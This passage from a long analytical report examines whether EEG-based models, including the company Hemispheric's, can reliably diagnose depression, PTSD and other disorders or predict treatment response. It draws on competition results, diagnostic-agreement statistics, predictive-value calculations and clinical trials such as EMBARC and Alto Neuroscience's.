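*EEG Foundation Challenge* (Aristimunha, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a public competition that has already tested how well EEG predicts a psychiatric score in unseen people. Researchers had recorded more than 3,000 people aged 5 to 21 with 128 electrodes during six activities, including resting, watching films and searching for symbols. Parents had answered a questionnaire about their child's behaviour. Entrants could train on public data and any other recordings. The organisers then tested the entries on unreleased recordings from different people.

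The questionnaire produced several scores. Entrants had to predict the one for "externalizing" problems such as aggression and rule-breaking, according to the Flemish supercomputing centre VSC. The organisers measured success by

score = typical prediction error / spread of the true values

A program that ignored the EEG and gave everyone the average would score 1, and a perfect one would score 0.

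The 2025 NeurIPS EEG competition's *Final Leaderboard* counts 1,183 teams and participants across its two challenges. The best score on this challenge was 0.978, so the winner's typical error was only 2.2% smaller than the trivial program's. Squaring the score gives 0.957, so the winning model explained about 4% of the variation between people. Only two other teams scored below 0.99.

The other challenge was to predict how quickly a person would respond in a visual task. The winner scored 0.887 and explained about 21% of the variation. This fits the pattern that passing states are easier to read from EEG than lasting traits.

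Even the 4% may not all reflect mental health. Aristimunha and colleagues note that age influences externalizing scores, and EEG changes a great deal between ages 5 and 21. A model could have gained some of its small advantage by estimating age. The leaderboard doesn't show how well a prediction from age and sex alone would have done.

The organisers also admitted that they had forgotten to shuffle the test samples. Neighbouring samples probably came from the same person, and some teams used this, presumably by combining their predictions. That was unfair in the competition but would be normal in a clinic, where clinicians know that all 15 minutes come from one patient. The result may therefore understate what a full session could reveal.

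There are other reasons to expect better from Hemispheric. It has recorded over 30 times as many people, and separating patients with severe PTSD from healthy people should be easier than ranking children by how their parents describe them. A parent's answers are also an imperfect measure of a child's mental health, which limits how well any model can predict them. But the competition's recordings had 128 electrodes, probably more than a quick-fitting dry headset has, and many skilled teams could predict almost nothing from them. Going from 4% to a clinically useful measure would take a very large improvement. More data alone seems unlikely to provide it, because Chen and colleagues gained less than one point on new people each time they doubled the data.

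### Nirit Lev's objection

Lev, the neurologist, wants to see results across ages, cultures, sexes and minorities because, she says in the Australian Jewish News article, patients will vary a lot and doctors need to know whether they can rely on the signal and act on it.

Average accuracy can hide the failures she is worried about. If a test is right for 90% of the 900 patients from a majority group but only 60% of the 100 from a minority, its overall accuracy is still 87%. The headset could cause such a gap. Roche's study of dry headsets left out people whose hair didn't suit the equipment, which a clinic can't do. Culture could also affect the result, since someone who rarely uses a tablet may respond to the tasks more slowly for reasons unrelated to illness.

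In the same article, Lalazar says the company's breakthrough is its model and data. That explains why the company thinks it can succeed where others haven't, but doesn't answer Lev's question about particular groups. The strongest point in the company's favour is that it recorded people in three countries, although this doesn't guarantee a good mix of ages or minorities at each site.

Hemispheric could answer her by publishing its error rates separately for each age group, sex, ethnic group and site. Each group would need enough patients to give a precise estimate. If a test detects 80% of 50 ill people, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and with 400 ill people it falls to about 4. A company with recordings from more than 100,000 people may already have groups of that size for the most common disorders in its data.

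## When a score counts as a diagnosis

Even a score that is reliable for every group of patients must do more to count as a diagnosis. Doctors also need it to track a disease, and patients must do better when doctors use it.

The HbA1c blood test for diabetes does all three. It measures how much sugar has attached to haemoglobin over the past two or three months, and two laboratories get nearly the same value from the same blood. People with higher values suffer more damage to their eyes and kidneys, and treatment that lowers the value reduces the damage.

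Many measurements don't meet this standard. A thermometer reliably detects a fever, but it can't show whether the cause is flu, malaria or an infected wound. A test can also track a disease closely and still be useless if doctors could learn the same thing from two minutes of questions.

The Jewish Chronicle reports that Hemispheric's platform is designed to give clinicians "objective measurements". An objective result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, which makes reliable measurement easier, but objectivity doesn't show that the score tracks a disease or improves care.

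### Tests the brain already has

Doctors already use several objective tests of the brain, including EEG, despite Lalazar's claim that every major organ has such tests "except the brain." Between seizures, many people with epilepsy produce brief, sharp discharges that a trained reader can see in an ordinary EEG. Only about one healthy adult in 200 produces them, so they are strong evidence of epilepsy in someone who has had an unexplained blackout. They also help neurologists identify the type of epilepsy, which affects the choice of drug. A normal recording is much weaker evidence against epilepsy, because a single routine EEG misses roughly half of people with the condition.

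The FDA cleared a blood test for Alzheimer's disease in May 2025. The test compares the levels of two proteins, p-tau217 and beta-amyloid, to estimate whether the brain contains amyloid plaques, the protein deposits typical of the disease. The FDA cited a study of 499 people with cognitive problems. About 92% of those who tested positive had plaques according to a brain scan or spinal-fluid test, and 97% of those who tested negative had none. Fewer than a fifth of participants got an unclear result. Some older people have plaques but no symptoms, so a positive result doesn't establish dementia on its own. But it can change a patient's care, because the newest Alzheimer's drugs remove amyloid and suit only people who have it.

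To compete with this, Hemispheric would have to offer something a blood test can't. EEG measures how the brain is working rather than which proteins it contains, so it might be better at tracking a patient's decline.

Hospitals also have a blood test for head injuries. It measures GFAP and UCH-L1, two proteins that damaged brain cells release, and helps doctors decide who can safely skip a CT scan. It is good at ruling out bleeding, but most people with a concussion have a normal scan. The test can't show whether a dizzy footballer has a concussion or when a soldier has recovered from one, so an accurate EEG test would be useful.

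Lalazar's claim holds best for depression, anxiety and PTSD. No laboratory test or scan in routine use confirms these disorders. A doctor may order a blood test for a patient with low mood, but only to look for another cause, such as an underactive thyroid. Calcalist includes early cognitive decline among the conditions that doctors still identify mainly through questionnaires and observation, but new blood tests are starting to change that.

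### Labels that doctors disagree about

The lack of an objective test for depression gives Hemispheric a market, but it also makes Descartes harder to train. To teach a model to recognise depression, the company must first decide which volunteers are depressed, and it has only interviews and questionnaires for that. These supply the reference labels, which the developers use both to train the model and to judge its answers.

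Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, measured how well clinicians agree on such labels. They were testing the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, shortly before its publication. At 11 academic centres, two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The researchers then calculated kappa:

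κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when clinicians always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two clinicians each diagnose depression in 30 of the same 100 patients. If they chose at random, they would agree on 58 patients on average (9 ill and 49 well). If they agree on 70, kappa is (0.70 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.29, close to the real result for depression.

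| Diagnosis | Kappa | Share of patients diagnosed | Chance that a second clinician confirms the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 13% | 81% |
| PTSD | 0.67 | 44% | 82% |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 25% | 60% |
| Mild traumatic brain injury | 0.36 | 8% | 41% |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 30% | 50% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 20% | 36% |

The shares are averages across the centres that studied each disorder. The last column is the share diagnosed plus kappa times the remaining share. It shows that when one clinician diagnosed depression, the other agreed only about half the time.

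Conditions were difficult because the clinicians used their ordinary interviews and many patients had several disorders at once. *Psychometric properties of the German version of the clinician-administered PTSD scale* reports on 87 people who were given a structured interview, which puts the same questions to everyone, twice. The yes-or-no diagnosis stayed the same for 76 of them, a kappa of 0.70, which is hardly better than in the American trials. But the severity scores from the two interviews agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.92. PTSD is therefore a sensible disorder for Hemispheric to start with, especially as the company describes its tool as a measure of severity.

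Unreliable labels also limit how accurate a perfect test can appear. Suppose that half the patients are truly depressed, that each clinician is right with probability a, and that the clinicians' mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, and the formula for kappa then simplifies to

κ = (2a − 1)²

A kappa of 0.28 gives a = 0.76, so even a flawless EEG test would match a clinician's diagnosis only 76% of the time. For PTSD, with a kappa of 0.67, the limit is 91%. Wong and colleagues, who cite the same figure of 0.28, suggest that accuracy above 90% on a single depression dataset may be unrealistic.

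Some studies report more than 90% anyway. Data leakage explains part of this, and the choice of patients probably explains more. *Explainable Temporal Deep Learning for EEG‐Based Depression Detection Using Resting‐State Brain Dynamics* used recordings from 122 college-age people who had filled in a depression questionnaire. It counted the 76 with low scores as healthy and the 30 with high scores as depressed, and left out the 16 in between, whom a doctor would most want help diagnosing.

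The public dataset on which REVE scored 96%, with 34 depressed and 30 healthy people, is also selective. According to *E-MDD*, the dataset's creators excluded anyone with psychotic symptoms, alcohol dependence or epilepsy, and the patients stopped their medication for two weeks before the first recording. Ordinary patients don't arrive already screened for these conditions and off their medication. *Beyond the label “major depressive disorder”* (2025), a systematic review, argues that EEG researchers need to describe the people they study in much more detail.

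More data can make up for random errors in the labels but not consistent ones. If clinicians mislabel a fifth of patients at random, a model trained on thousands of people can still learn the right pattern. But if clinicians tend to miss depression in men who complain of pain rather than sadness, the model will learn to classify such men as healthy, and a test against the same clinicians' labels would count those errors as correct answers.

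### When the model disagrees with the doctor

A mismatch between model and label can come from the label. Wong's team looked at the people its depression model had misclassified. The healthy people it had classified as depressed had more symptoms, on average, than the other healthy people, and the patients it had missed had milder symptoms than the other patients. The model may have been responding to severity, which the labels had reduced to "ill" or "well".

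The patients' own answers support this. At one of the two test sites, their average score on a standard depression questionnaire was 16, with a typical spread of 12. A score of 13 or below counts as no depression, so many of the patients labelled depressed must have reported few symptoms at the time. Some patients in the dataset had already returned to normal life and were being treated only to prevent a relapse.

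Lalazar told Calcalist that his planned biological subtypes would reflect each patient's physiology as well as a doctor's opinion. They are worth trying because people can meet the criteria for depression with different combinations of symptoms, as *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* points out. The DSM-5 requires five of the nine symptoms, so two patients with the same diagnosis may share only one. If depression is several diseases, a model that only reproduces the diagnosis will miss the differences between them.

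But Hemispheric can't defend every disagreement with a doctor by saying that the model has seen something deeper. It would need evidence that doesn't come from the same labels. One kind is finding the same subtypes again in new people. *Brain contrastive modeling reveals depression subtypes with distinct treatment response and progression* did this with functional MRI. The researchers found two subtypes in one large collection of scans, and when they analyzed another separately, with 1,248 depressed and 1,088 healthy people, they again found two with similar patterns of brain activity. The similar patterns are more persuasive than the matching number of subtypes, since a program that sorts people into groups will usually find some groups in any data. It is still uncertain whether a scalp recording contains enough information to do the same.

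Another kind of evidence is what happens to patients later. Hemispheric could train Descartes to predict who will relapse, enter hospital or return to work within a year. These outcomes matter directly to patients and depend less on one clinician's judgement in one interview. However, the company would have to follow thousands of people for a long time.

### What a positive result means

Lalazar told Calcalist that he imagines patients getting a brain test in their primary care office, "as routine as a blood test". Most people in such an office don't have the disorder being tested for, which greatly changes what a positive result means.

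Two figures describe a test's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of ill people it flags, and specificity is the share of well people it clears. Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine-learning for depression classification based on a three-component EEG marker*, report a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 88% for an eight-electrode dry headset, so 85% for both is a reasonable example. A patient who tests positive needs a different figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who really are ill:

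PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of the tested people who have the disorder. Depression affects about 5% of adults worldwide, according to *Resting-state EEG activity as a Biomarker and Treatment Target in Depression*. The table uses 6% for primary care and 50% for a specialist clinic, with 1,000 people tested in each:

| | Primary care | Specialist clinic |
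|---|---|---|
| People with depression | 60 | 500 |
| Correctly flagged | 51 | 425 |
| Wrongly flagged | 141 | 75 |
| Missed | 9 | 75 |
| Positive predictive value | 27% | 85% |

The test is equally accurate in both places, but in primary care almost three out of four positive results are wrong. There are so many more healthy people there that even a small error rate among them produces more false positives than there are real cases. With the same sensitivity, the test would need a specificity of about 98.6% for 80% of positive results in primary care to be correct.

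Testing for several disorders at once makes false alarms more likely. If a report covered all six of Hemispheric's original targets, each with a specificity of 85%, and the errors were independent, 1 − 0.85⁶ = 62% of healthy people would get at least one false alarm. In practice the errors would probably overlap, so fewer people would be affected, but some of them would get several false alarms.

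A test with a predictive value of 27% can still be useful as a first step. A clinic could interview only the 192 people the test flagged, rather than all 1,000, and find 51 of the 60 with depression. But primary care already has the PHQ-9, a free nine-question form that patients can fill in within a few minutes. Its sensitivity and specificity are roughly 85% compared with a careful interview. A headset that did equally well would cost more and add little. To be worth using, it would have to be more accurate or help with people whom questionnaires serve badly, such as those who hide their symptoms.

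### Depression

Published EEG results for depression look good in small studies but much weaker in large ones. One of the most studied signs is frontal alpha asymmetry, a difference in alpha rhythm strength between the left and right sides of the forehead. *Meta analysis of resting frontal alpha asymmetry as a biomarker of depression* (Luo, Tang and Fan, 2025) combined 23 studies with 1,928 depressed people and 2,604 others. The groups differed, but the effect was small and the asymmetry had limited diagnostic value.

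A difference between groups can be real and still say almost nothing about one person. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, with averages d standard deviations apart, the best possible cut-off classifies this share of people correctly:

accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Researchers usually call a d of about 0.2 small, and it gives an accuracy of 54%. For 85%, d would have to be about 2.1, ten times as large.

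Machine learning can combine many weak signs into a stronger one. Zhang's team reached 85% accuracy this way, but with only 48 people from one hospital. They also seem to have picked their three EEG measurements after comparing all 48 people, including those they later used as test cases. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (Racz and Csukly, 2026) found that choosing measurements this way raised accuracy by about nine points on average in its own experiments. *Opportunities and Challenges for Clinical Practice in Detecting Depression Using EEG* (Mulc, Vukojevic and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 80% accuracy from 140 recordings.

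Wong's team probably ran the best test at independent sites, using a dataset of 416 patients and 411 healthy people. Balanced accuracy was 82% for new people from the sites used in training, but fell to 63% for the 192 people at two sites the team had held back. The best of the earlier methods averaged 53% at those two sites, barely better than guessing. Part of the 82% may have come from recognising the site instead of the illness.

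One of Wong's findings favours Hemispheric. As the team increased the number of training sites from two to six, accuracy at one unseen site rose steadily to 70%. Hemispheric has its own laboratories in several countries, so it is well placed to add more sites, provided that each one records both patients and healthy people.

Other tests on unfamiliar data also give low scores. On a depression task with resting EEG, Lu and colleagues report a score of 0.70 for the best of 12 models and between 0.50 and 0.61 for the rest. Guessing would score 0.50. *NeuroNarrator* (2026) describes a model that interprets EEG in words. When its developers tested it on a depression dataset without further training, its balanced accuracy was 53%.

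Functional MRI has also struggled to identify depression, even though it shows deep brain structures far better than EEG does. *Functional connectivity signatures of major depressive disorder* used it on two collections with 2,338 and 1,039 people, and average accuracy for depression was 61%. The same methods identified a person's sex with 73 to 81% accuracy, so the scans did contain information that differed between people. Either depression has weak and varied effects on the brain at rest, or the diagnostic labels are too unreliable to reveal a clear effect. Hemispheric's tasks might bring out differences that don't appear at rest.

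A score used to follow patients over time must also change as they recover. *Performance of Conventional EEG Biomarkers Across Different Clinical Phases* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 people with acute depression, 23 in the maintenance phase of treatment and 27 healthy people. A good marker should be furthest from normal in the acute group and closer to normal in the maintenance group. Almost none of the standard EEG measurements followed that order. The study compared different people rather than the same people over time, so individual differences may have hidden a real trend.

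### Schizophrenia and concussion

The results for schizophrenia vary even more between datasets. Racz and Csukly tested REVE on three public datasets, using people who were not in the training data. It was 83% accurate on 84 adolescents, 73% on 28 adults and 59% on 77 other adults. A simpler classifier, which made one judgment per person instead of one for every five seconds of recording, scored 81%, 56% and 73% on the same datasets. The two methods were about equally accurate on the adolescents, but REVE did better on the smaller adult dataset and the simpler classifier did better on the larger one, so neither method's scores give a dependable estimate of its accuracy at a new clinic.

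Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues (2025), in *EEG-Bench*, compared three foundation models with two simple statistical methods on 11 clinical tasks. None of the people in the test data appeared in the training data. These are the balanced accuracies for six of the tasks:

| Task | Test samples | Best simple method | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal hospital EEG | 276 | 72% | 84% |
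| Epilepsy | 389 | 53% | 74% |
| Parkinson's disease | 153 | 66% | 69% |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 11 | 72% | 74% |
| Mild traumatic brain injury | 28 | 81% | 74% |
| Schizophrenia | 13 | 68% | 55% |

The foundation models clearly did better on the two largest tasks, both of which involve the kind of hospital EEG that doctors already know how to read. The simple methods did better on concussion and schizophrenia, the two tasks that match Hemispheric's original targets. However, the benchmark included only older models, and Chen and colleagues have since found that foundation models outperform specialised ones on most tasks.

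The small test groups matter more than the choice of model. The 68% for schizophrenia corresponds to 6 of 7 patients and 3 of 6 healthy people, and one more correct answer would have raised the score by seven or eight points. The 81% for concussion corresponds to 14 of 19 samples from injured people and 8 of 9 from uninjured people. The full dataset has 177 samples from 62 people, so these 28 samples probably came from about ten people. LaBraM's score on that task also varied widely between five runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points. These results are too little evidence to say whether EEG can detect a concussion.

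### Alzheimer's disease and PTSD

EEG is more likely to detect dementia than depression, because dementia damages the cortex and slows its rhythms. Clinicians also agree on a dementia diagnosis more often. But doctors seldom need EEG to recognize dementia once the symptoms are obvious. Because Hemispheric is interested in early signs of decline, the more important test is whether its model can detect mild cognitive impairment, a stage that often comes before dementia.

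*Electroencephalography in Subjective Cognitive Decline and Mild Cognitive Impairment*, a systematic review, found eight reports of EEG models for classifying people at these early stages. Several gave encouraging results, but the review concludes that the research hasn't established how accurate EEG is for an individual patient. Studies used different electrodes, tasks and definitions of brain rhythms, and many examined a long list of measurements without naming the main one in advance. If a team tries 20 unrelated measurements, one will typically pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by luck.

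There is even less evidence on whether such a test improves care. *The AHEPA EEG benchmark* covers programs that distinguish Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing. Most of the studies it reviews report how often the program was right, but not enough to judge whether it would help doctors make better decisions. They also report too little about calibration, such as whether about 70% of the patients given a 70% probability of disease have it.

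Public evidence seems thinnest for PTSD, the disorder for which Hemispheric says it already has a tool. Researchers have found differences between the average EEGs of veterans with and without PTSD, but these may be too small to diagnose one person. EEG-Bench has no PTSD task. *NeuroAtlas* (Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues, 2026) includes about 260,000 hours of EEG from 42 datasets, but its clinical part covers epilepsy, sleep medicine and estimating a person's age from their brain activity. Even if Hemispheric's PTSD test is very accurate, outsiders therefore can't tell. They could judge it if the company published its error rates on veterans whom an independent team had recruited and diagnosed.

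### Telling one disorder from another

Nearly all of these studies test whether a program can tell patients from healthy volunteers. Doctors rarely have to make that distinction. A veteran who sleeps badly, loses his temper and can't concentrate already knows something is wrong, and his doctor needs to know whether it is PTSD, depression, the effects of a concussion or some combination.

Regier's trials show how much diagnoses can overlap. At the Houston centres, 39 patients in the group selected for possible mild traumatic brain injury completed both interviews. At least one clinician diagnosed the brain injury in 21 of them, depression in 27 and PTSD in 37. The training data for a model that separates people with "pure" PTSD from healthy volunteers would include few patients like these.

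Such a model might also be detecting something that many disorders share, such as poor sleep, medication or general distress. It would then distinguish patients from healthy volunteers well, but do badly in a clinic where it had to distinguish one disorder from another. The specialist clinic in the earlier example had 500 patients with depression and 500 without. If those without depression had other disorders, and the test's specificity for them was 60% instead of 85%, the test would wrongly flag 200 of them. The positive predictive value would fall from 85% to 425/625, or 68%.

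EEG can sometimes help separate causes that look alike. *The role of the electroencephalogram (EEG) in determining the aetiology of psychosis* (Fanshawe, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) reviews how accurately EEG identifies the cause of a patient's psychosis. Illnesses such as encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, can resemble schizophrenia but need different treatment. Separating depression from PTSD is probably harder, since neither has a known cause that shows up in an ordinary recording.

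Researchers in a study listed on TrialX, a clinical trials website, plan to test whether an EEG marker can distinguish PTSD from other conditions. They will use existing recordings from 107 people with PTSD, 126 with traumatic brain injury, 87 with both, 80 with depression and 256 with none of these. The listing gives no results. The marker seems to come from EEG recorded during sleep, so even a good result wouldn't transfer directly to a 15-minute session of games. Hemispheric could make the same comparison with its own recordings if clinicians assessed each volunteer for all of these disorders, not only the one that brought them to the laboratory.

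## Whether EEG can help choose a treatment

A veteran with symptoms of both PTSD and depression may care more about which treatment will work than about which diagnosis he gets. Hemispheric says its model can help choose the treatment too. Littwin told The Times of Israel, in the interview that the Australian Jewish News republished, that a patient's brain profile "enables clinicians to predict the efficacy of treatments". Doctors now choose psychiatric treatments largely by trial and error. An antidepressant needs about four weeks at a full dose before doctors can judge whether it works, so a patient who tries three can lose several months.

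### Who improves, and who improves because of the drug

A prognostic sign identifies patients who are likely to do well whichever treatment they get, while a predictive sign identifies those who benefit more from one treatment than from another. *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry* (Khalsa, Barch and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by academics, regulators and drug-company scientists, notes that predictive signs, unlike prognostic ones, can directly guide the choice of treatment.

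The table uses invented figures to show the difference. A patient "responds" if their symptom score falls by at least half.

| | Respond to the drug | Respond to placebo | Benefit from the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prognostic sign present | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Prognostic sign absent | 35% | 20% | 15 points |
| Predictive sign present | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Predictive sign absent | 35% | 35% | 0 points |

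The drug column is the same in both examples, so a study that gave everyone the drug couldn't tell the two signs apart. Researchers also need the placebo column, or a column for a second drug. They can then calculate the interaction:

interaction = (A₊ − B₊) − (A₋ − B₋)

A and B are the response rates on the two treatments, with plus for patients who have the sign and minus for those who don't. The interaction is 0 for the prognostic sign and 30 percentage points for the predictive one.

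Even a predictive sign may not change what a doctor should do. If drug A beats drug B by 20 points in patients with the sign and by 5 points in patients without it, everyone should get A, unless its side effects or price outweigh the 5-point advantage.

A well-known prognostic sign in EEG research comes from EMBARC, an American trial that randomly assigned 309 people with depression to the antidepressant sertraline or a placebo for eight weeks. *Neural Predictors of the Antidepressant Placebo Response* reports that, among 248 of them, people with more theta activity (a slow rhythm) in one region near the front of the brain improved more, whether they took sertraline or the placebo. The sign could therefore help a doctor reassure a patient, but it gives no reason to prescribe sertraline.

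### Why the trial has to be randomised

Nobody can treat the same episode of depression twice, once with each drug, so researchers have to compare different people. If doctors choose the treatments, the groups differ from the start. For example, if psychiatrists reserve one drug for patients who didn't improve on others, its results will look poor, and an EEG sign that is common in hard-to-treat patients could seem like a reason to avoid it. Random assignment makes the groups alike except for chance differences.

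For PTSD, Hemispheric could compare sertraline with trauma-focused psychotherapy, since both are standard treatments. It would first finalize the model and its cut-off score, so that nobody could adjust them to fit the results. Every patient would take the EEG test, and a computer would split those above the cut-off evenly between the two treatments, and do the same for those below it. The clinicians rating symptoms afterwards would know neither the score nor the treatment. The main result would be how much the difference in outcomes between the two treatments depends on whether patients scored above or below the cut-off (the interaction).

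A trial testing whether EEG can help choose between two treatments has to be large. If about 40% of patients respond overall, a trial needs roughly 190 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference in response rate between the treatments. It needs about 750 to detect whether that difference is 20 points larger in one EEG group than in another, because each of the four response rates comes from only a quarter of the patients.

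A company can save money by enrolling only patients above the cut-off and comparing the drug with a placebo. This can show that the drug works for those patients, but it might work just as well for patients below the cut-off. Khalsa and colleagues therefore stress that researchers should test both groups.

### Early results from many small studies

Most early research fell well short of this design. *Electroencephalographic biomarkers for treatment response prediction in major depressive illness* (2019), by Widge and colleagues, pooled studies that had used EEG to predict whether depressed patients would respond to treatment. According to *Quantitative Electroencephalography in Guiding Treatment of Major Depression*, the team found 76 suitable studies, 53 of which reported enough detail to combine, and on average EEG correctly identified 72% of the patients who responded and 68% of those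 who didn't.

If 40% of patients respond to a drug, those figures mean that about 60% of the patients the EEG selects will respond, compared with about 22% of the rest. That would be useful, but the pooled figures are probably too high. Only 6 of 71 apparently successful EEG measurements had gone through cross-validation, which tests a formula on patients who weren't used to create it. Of 36 studies that tried several measurements, 24 didn't correct for the extra chances of a lucky result. Small studies with disappointing results also seemed to be missing from the literature. Widge's team recommended against using EEG to choose psychiatric treatments until researchers had fixed these problems.

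A larger trial, iSPOT-D, randomly assigned patients to one of three antidepressants: escitalopram, sertraline or venlafaxine. The organisers planned to enrol 2,016 patients, according to the protocol, *International Study to Predict Optimized Treatment for Depression (iSPOT-D)*. The published analyses cover 1,008, who joined between 2008 and 2013. The trial had no placebo group because the organisers wanted to imitate ordinary practice, where doctors choose between active drugs, as *Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model Based on Pretreatment Symptoms* explains. iSPOT-D could therefore reveal signs that a patient would do better on one drug than another, but not who would have recovered without medication. Patients and doctors also knew which drug each patient was taking, which can influence symptom ratings.

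It found a link between treatment response and frontal alpha asymmetry, the left-right difference in alpha rhythm that has little value for diagnosing depression. Women who responded to escitalopram or sertraline had a more right-sided pattern than women who didn't, but there was no such difference with venlafaxine. *Stability of frontal alpha asymmetry in depressed patients during antidepressant treatment* reports that the pattern was still there after eight weeks of treatment.

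But the evidence is thin. The eight-week result had a p-value of 0.028 in a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.056, just above the 0.05 threshold. The result also came from the same patients as the original finding, so it isn't an independent replication. Finding an effect with two drugs but not a third doesn't establish that the drugs differ, which would require a test of the interaction.

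### A signature for sertraline

The best-known result comes from EMBARC, which did have a placebo group. *An electroencephalographic signature predicts antidepressant response in major depression* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used EEG recorded before treatment, while EMBARC's patients sat still. Of the 266 patients with recordings, 228 had usable ones.

The team's program combines the signals from 54 electrodes into a few weighted mixtures, measures the strength of a rhythm in each, and adds up the results:

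predicted improvement = Σ βₖ × average over time of (wₖ · x)²

Here x is the set of voltages at one moment, wₖ is the set of electrode weights in mixture k, and βₖ is the weight given to that mixture. The program learns both sets of weights together and keeps the number of mixtures small, which reduces the risk of fitting quirks of these particular patients.

The researchers tried four frequency bands, each with eyes open and eyes closed. For sertraline, only the alpha rhythm with eyes open predicted improvement. In patients left out of the training, the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.60, so the prediction explained about 36% of the variation. When the prediction used symptoms, age, childhood trauma and similar information instead, the correlation was only 0.26. When the team trained the program at three hospitals and tested it at the fourth, the EEG correlation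 fell to 0.45, or about 20% of the variation. This is still far more than the 4% that the winning team explained in the 2025 EEG Foundation Challenge.

For patients on placebo, the sertraline formula predicted nothing. To illustrate its possible use, the team divided each treatment group in half by predicted improvement:

| Predicted improvement on sertraline | Responded to sertraline | Responded to placebo |
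|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 65% | 35% |
| Below the median | 20% | 34% |

The interaction is (65 − 35) − (20 − 34) = 44 points. Sertraline beat placebo by 30 points in one half of the patients, but by only about 8 points across all of them. Patients in the other half did worse on sertraline than on placebo, but each of the four groups had only 55 to 60 people, so that difference could be due to chance.

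If a clinic gave everyone sertraline, about 43% would respond. If it used the EEG to give sertraline only to the upper half and gave the rest a placebo, about 50% would respond overall. That figure might be higher if the rest got a treatment that suited them better.

Wu and colleagues also looked for such a treatment among 152 other patients who had received magnetic brain stimulation along with psychotherapy. Those with a weak sertraline signature had a larger fall in anxiety after one type of stimulation. This was the only one of eight comparisons to pass the team's statistical threshold, and the patients had not been randomly assigned to stimulation or sertraline. The result justifies a randomized trial comparing the two, but is not yet enough to send patients for stimulation.

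The signature also needs a new trial. Wu and colleagues found it was stronger in 51 people who had partly responded to an antidepressant than in 21 for whom at least two had failed, but they took those responses from treatment histories. They acknowledge that nobody had replicated the specific prediction in an entirely independent sample. EMBARC also enrolled only people who were off medication and for whom no antidepressant had failed in their current episode, but this has already happened to many patients who need help choosing a drug.

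Waller, Carpenter and Jones (2026) studied the same recordings in *Transient frontal spectral events from EEG predict antidepressant response to sertraline*, examining brief bursts of activity instead of averages. The bursts predicted how much depression scores changed, but not which patients counted as responders. The researchers write that earlier EEG models of this kind have not yet had a significant effect on care.

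### Alto Neuroscience's trials

Amit Etkin, one of the senior researchers on the sertraline study, founded Alto Neuroscience, a Californian company that develops psychiatric drugs alongside tests for selecting patients. Its record is the closest thing to a practical trial of Hemispheric's idea, although only one of the five programmes below selects patients by EEG:

| Drug | Condition | Patients | How Alto selected them | Result |
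|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTO-100 | Depression | 301 | Memory test | No benefit over placebo |
| ALTO-203 | Depression with loss of pleasure | 69 | Symptoms | Missed its main goal |
| ALTO-101 | Cognitive problems in schizophrenia | 83 | Diagnosis | Missed its main goal |
| ALTO-300 | Depression | About 200 planned | EEG | Due in first half of 2027 |
| ALTO-207 | Treatment-resistant depression | About 178 planned | Earlier drug failures and severity | Due in second half of 2027 |

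An earlier trial had suggested that the drug ALTO-100 helped people with poor memory, so Alto Neuroscience tested it in such patients at 34 American sites. The trial failed in 2024, with patients on the drug improving no more over six weeks than those on placebo. Because the biomarker was poor memory, the result isn't direct evidence against EEG, but it shows that a promising biomarker can lead to a failed trial. The sertraline signature hasn't yet faced a comparable test.

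Psychiatric Times' *ALTO-203 Fails to Primary Efficacy Endpoint* reports the second failure, in which the drug didn't significantly improve patients' mood. The ALTO-101 trial used EEG to measure the drug's effect, not to select patients. Alto Neuroscience announced in April 2026 that the main EEG measure had narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052) and that the company wouldn't develop the drug for schizophrenia on its own. It later reported clear changes in several other EEG measures, but these came from further analyses done after the main one had failed.

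ALTO-300 is the trial that matters most for Hemispheric. The drug is agomelatine, an antidepressant approved in Europe and Australia but not in the United States. Avissar, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *ALTO-300 as Adjunctive Treatment for Major Depressive Disorder Supported by Mechanistic Validation*, describe the EEG sign as the sample entropy of fast "gamma" activity, a measure of how irregular it is:

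sample entropy = −ln(A/B)

B is the number of pairs of short stretches in the recording that match, and A is the number of those pairs that still match when each stretch is extended by one reading. The entropy is 0.11 if 90 of 100 pairs still match and 0.69 if only 50 do.

Alto found this sign in an earlier trial with 239 patients and believes that high entropy reflects low dopamine, which the drug raises. When 12 healthy men consumed a mixture designed to lower their dopamine, their gamma entropy rose. This makes the sign more plausible, but Avissar and colleagues report no placebo comparison from the 239-patient trial, so the sign could just predict who will improve whether or not they take the drug. Tense muscles also add irregular activity at gamma frequencies.

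In the current trial, patients take ALTO-300 or a placebo for six weeks on top of an antidepressant that hasn't helped enough. After an interim analysis of 87 patients with the EEG sign, Alto Neuroscience added about 50 more, for a total of about 200. With 100 in each group, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.4 standard deviations, somewhat more than the 0.3 that Wu and colleagues give as typical for antidepressants. The company once expected results in early 2025, but it has since tightened its checks on who may enrol and now expects results in the first half of 2027 (Alto Neuroscience, 2026).

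A good result would be Alto's first of its kind, but it could be due to the drug alone rather than to selecting patients by EEG. Agomelatine already works about as well as other antidepressants in unselected patients. To show that the test helps, Alto would also have to show that patients without the sign benefit less.

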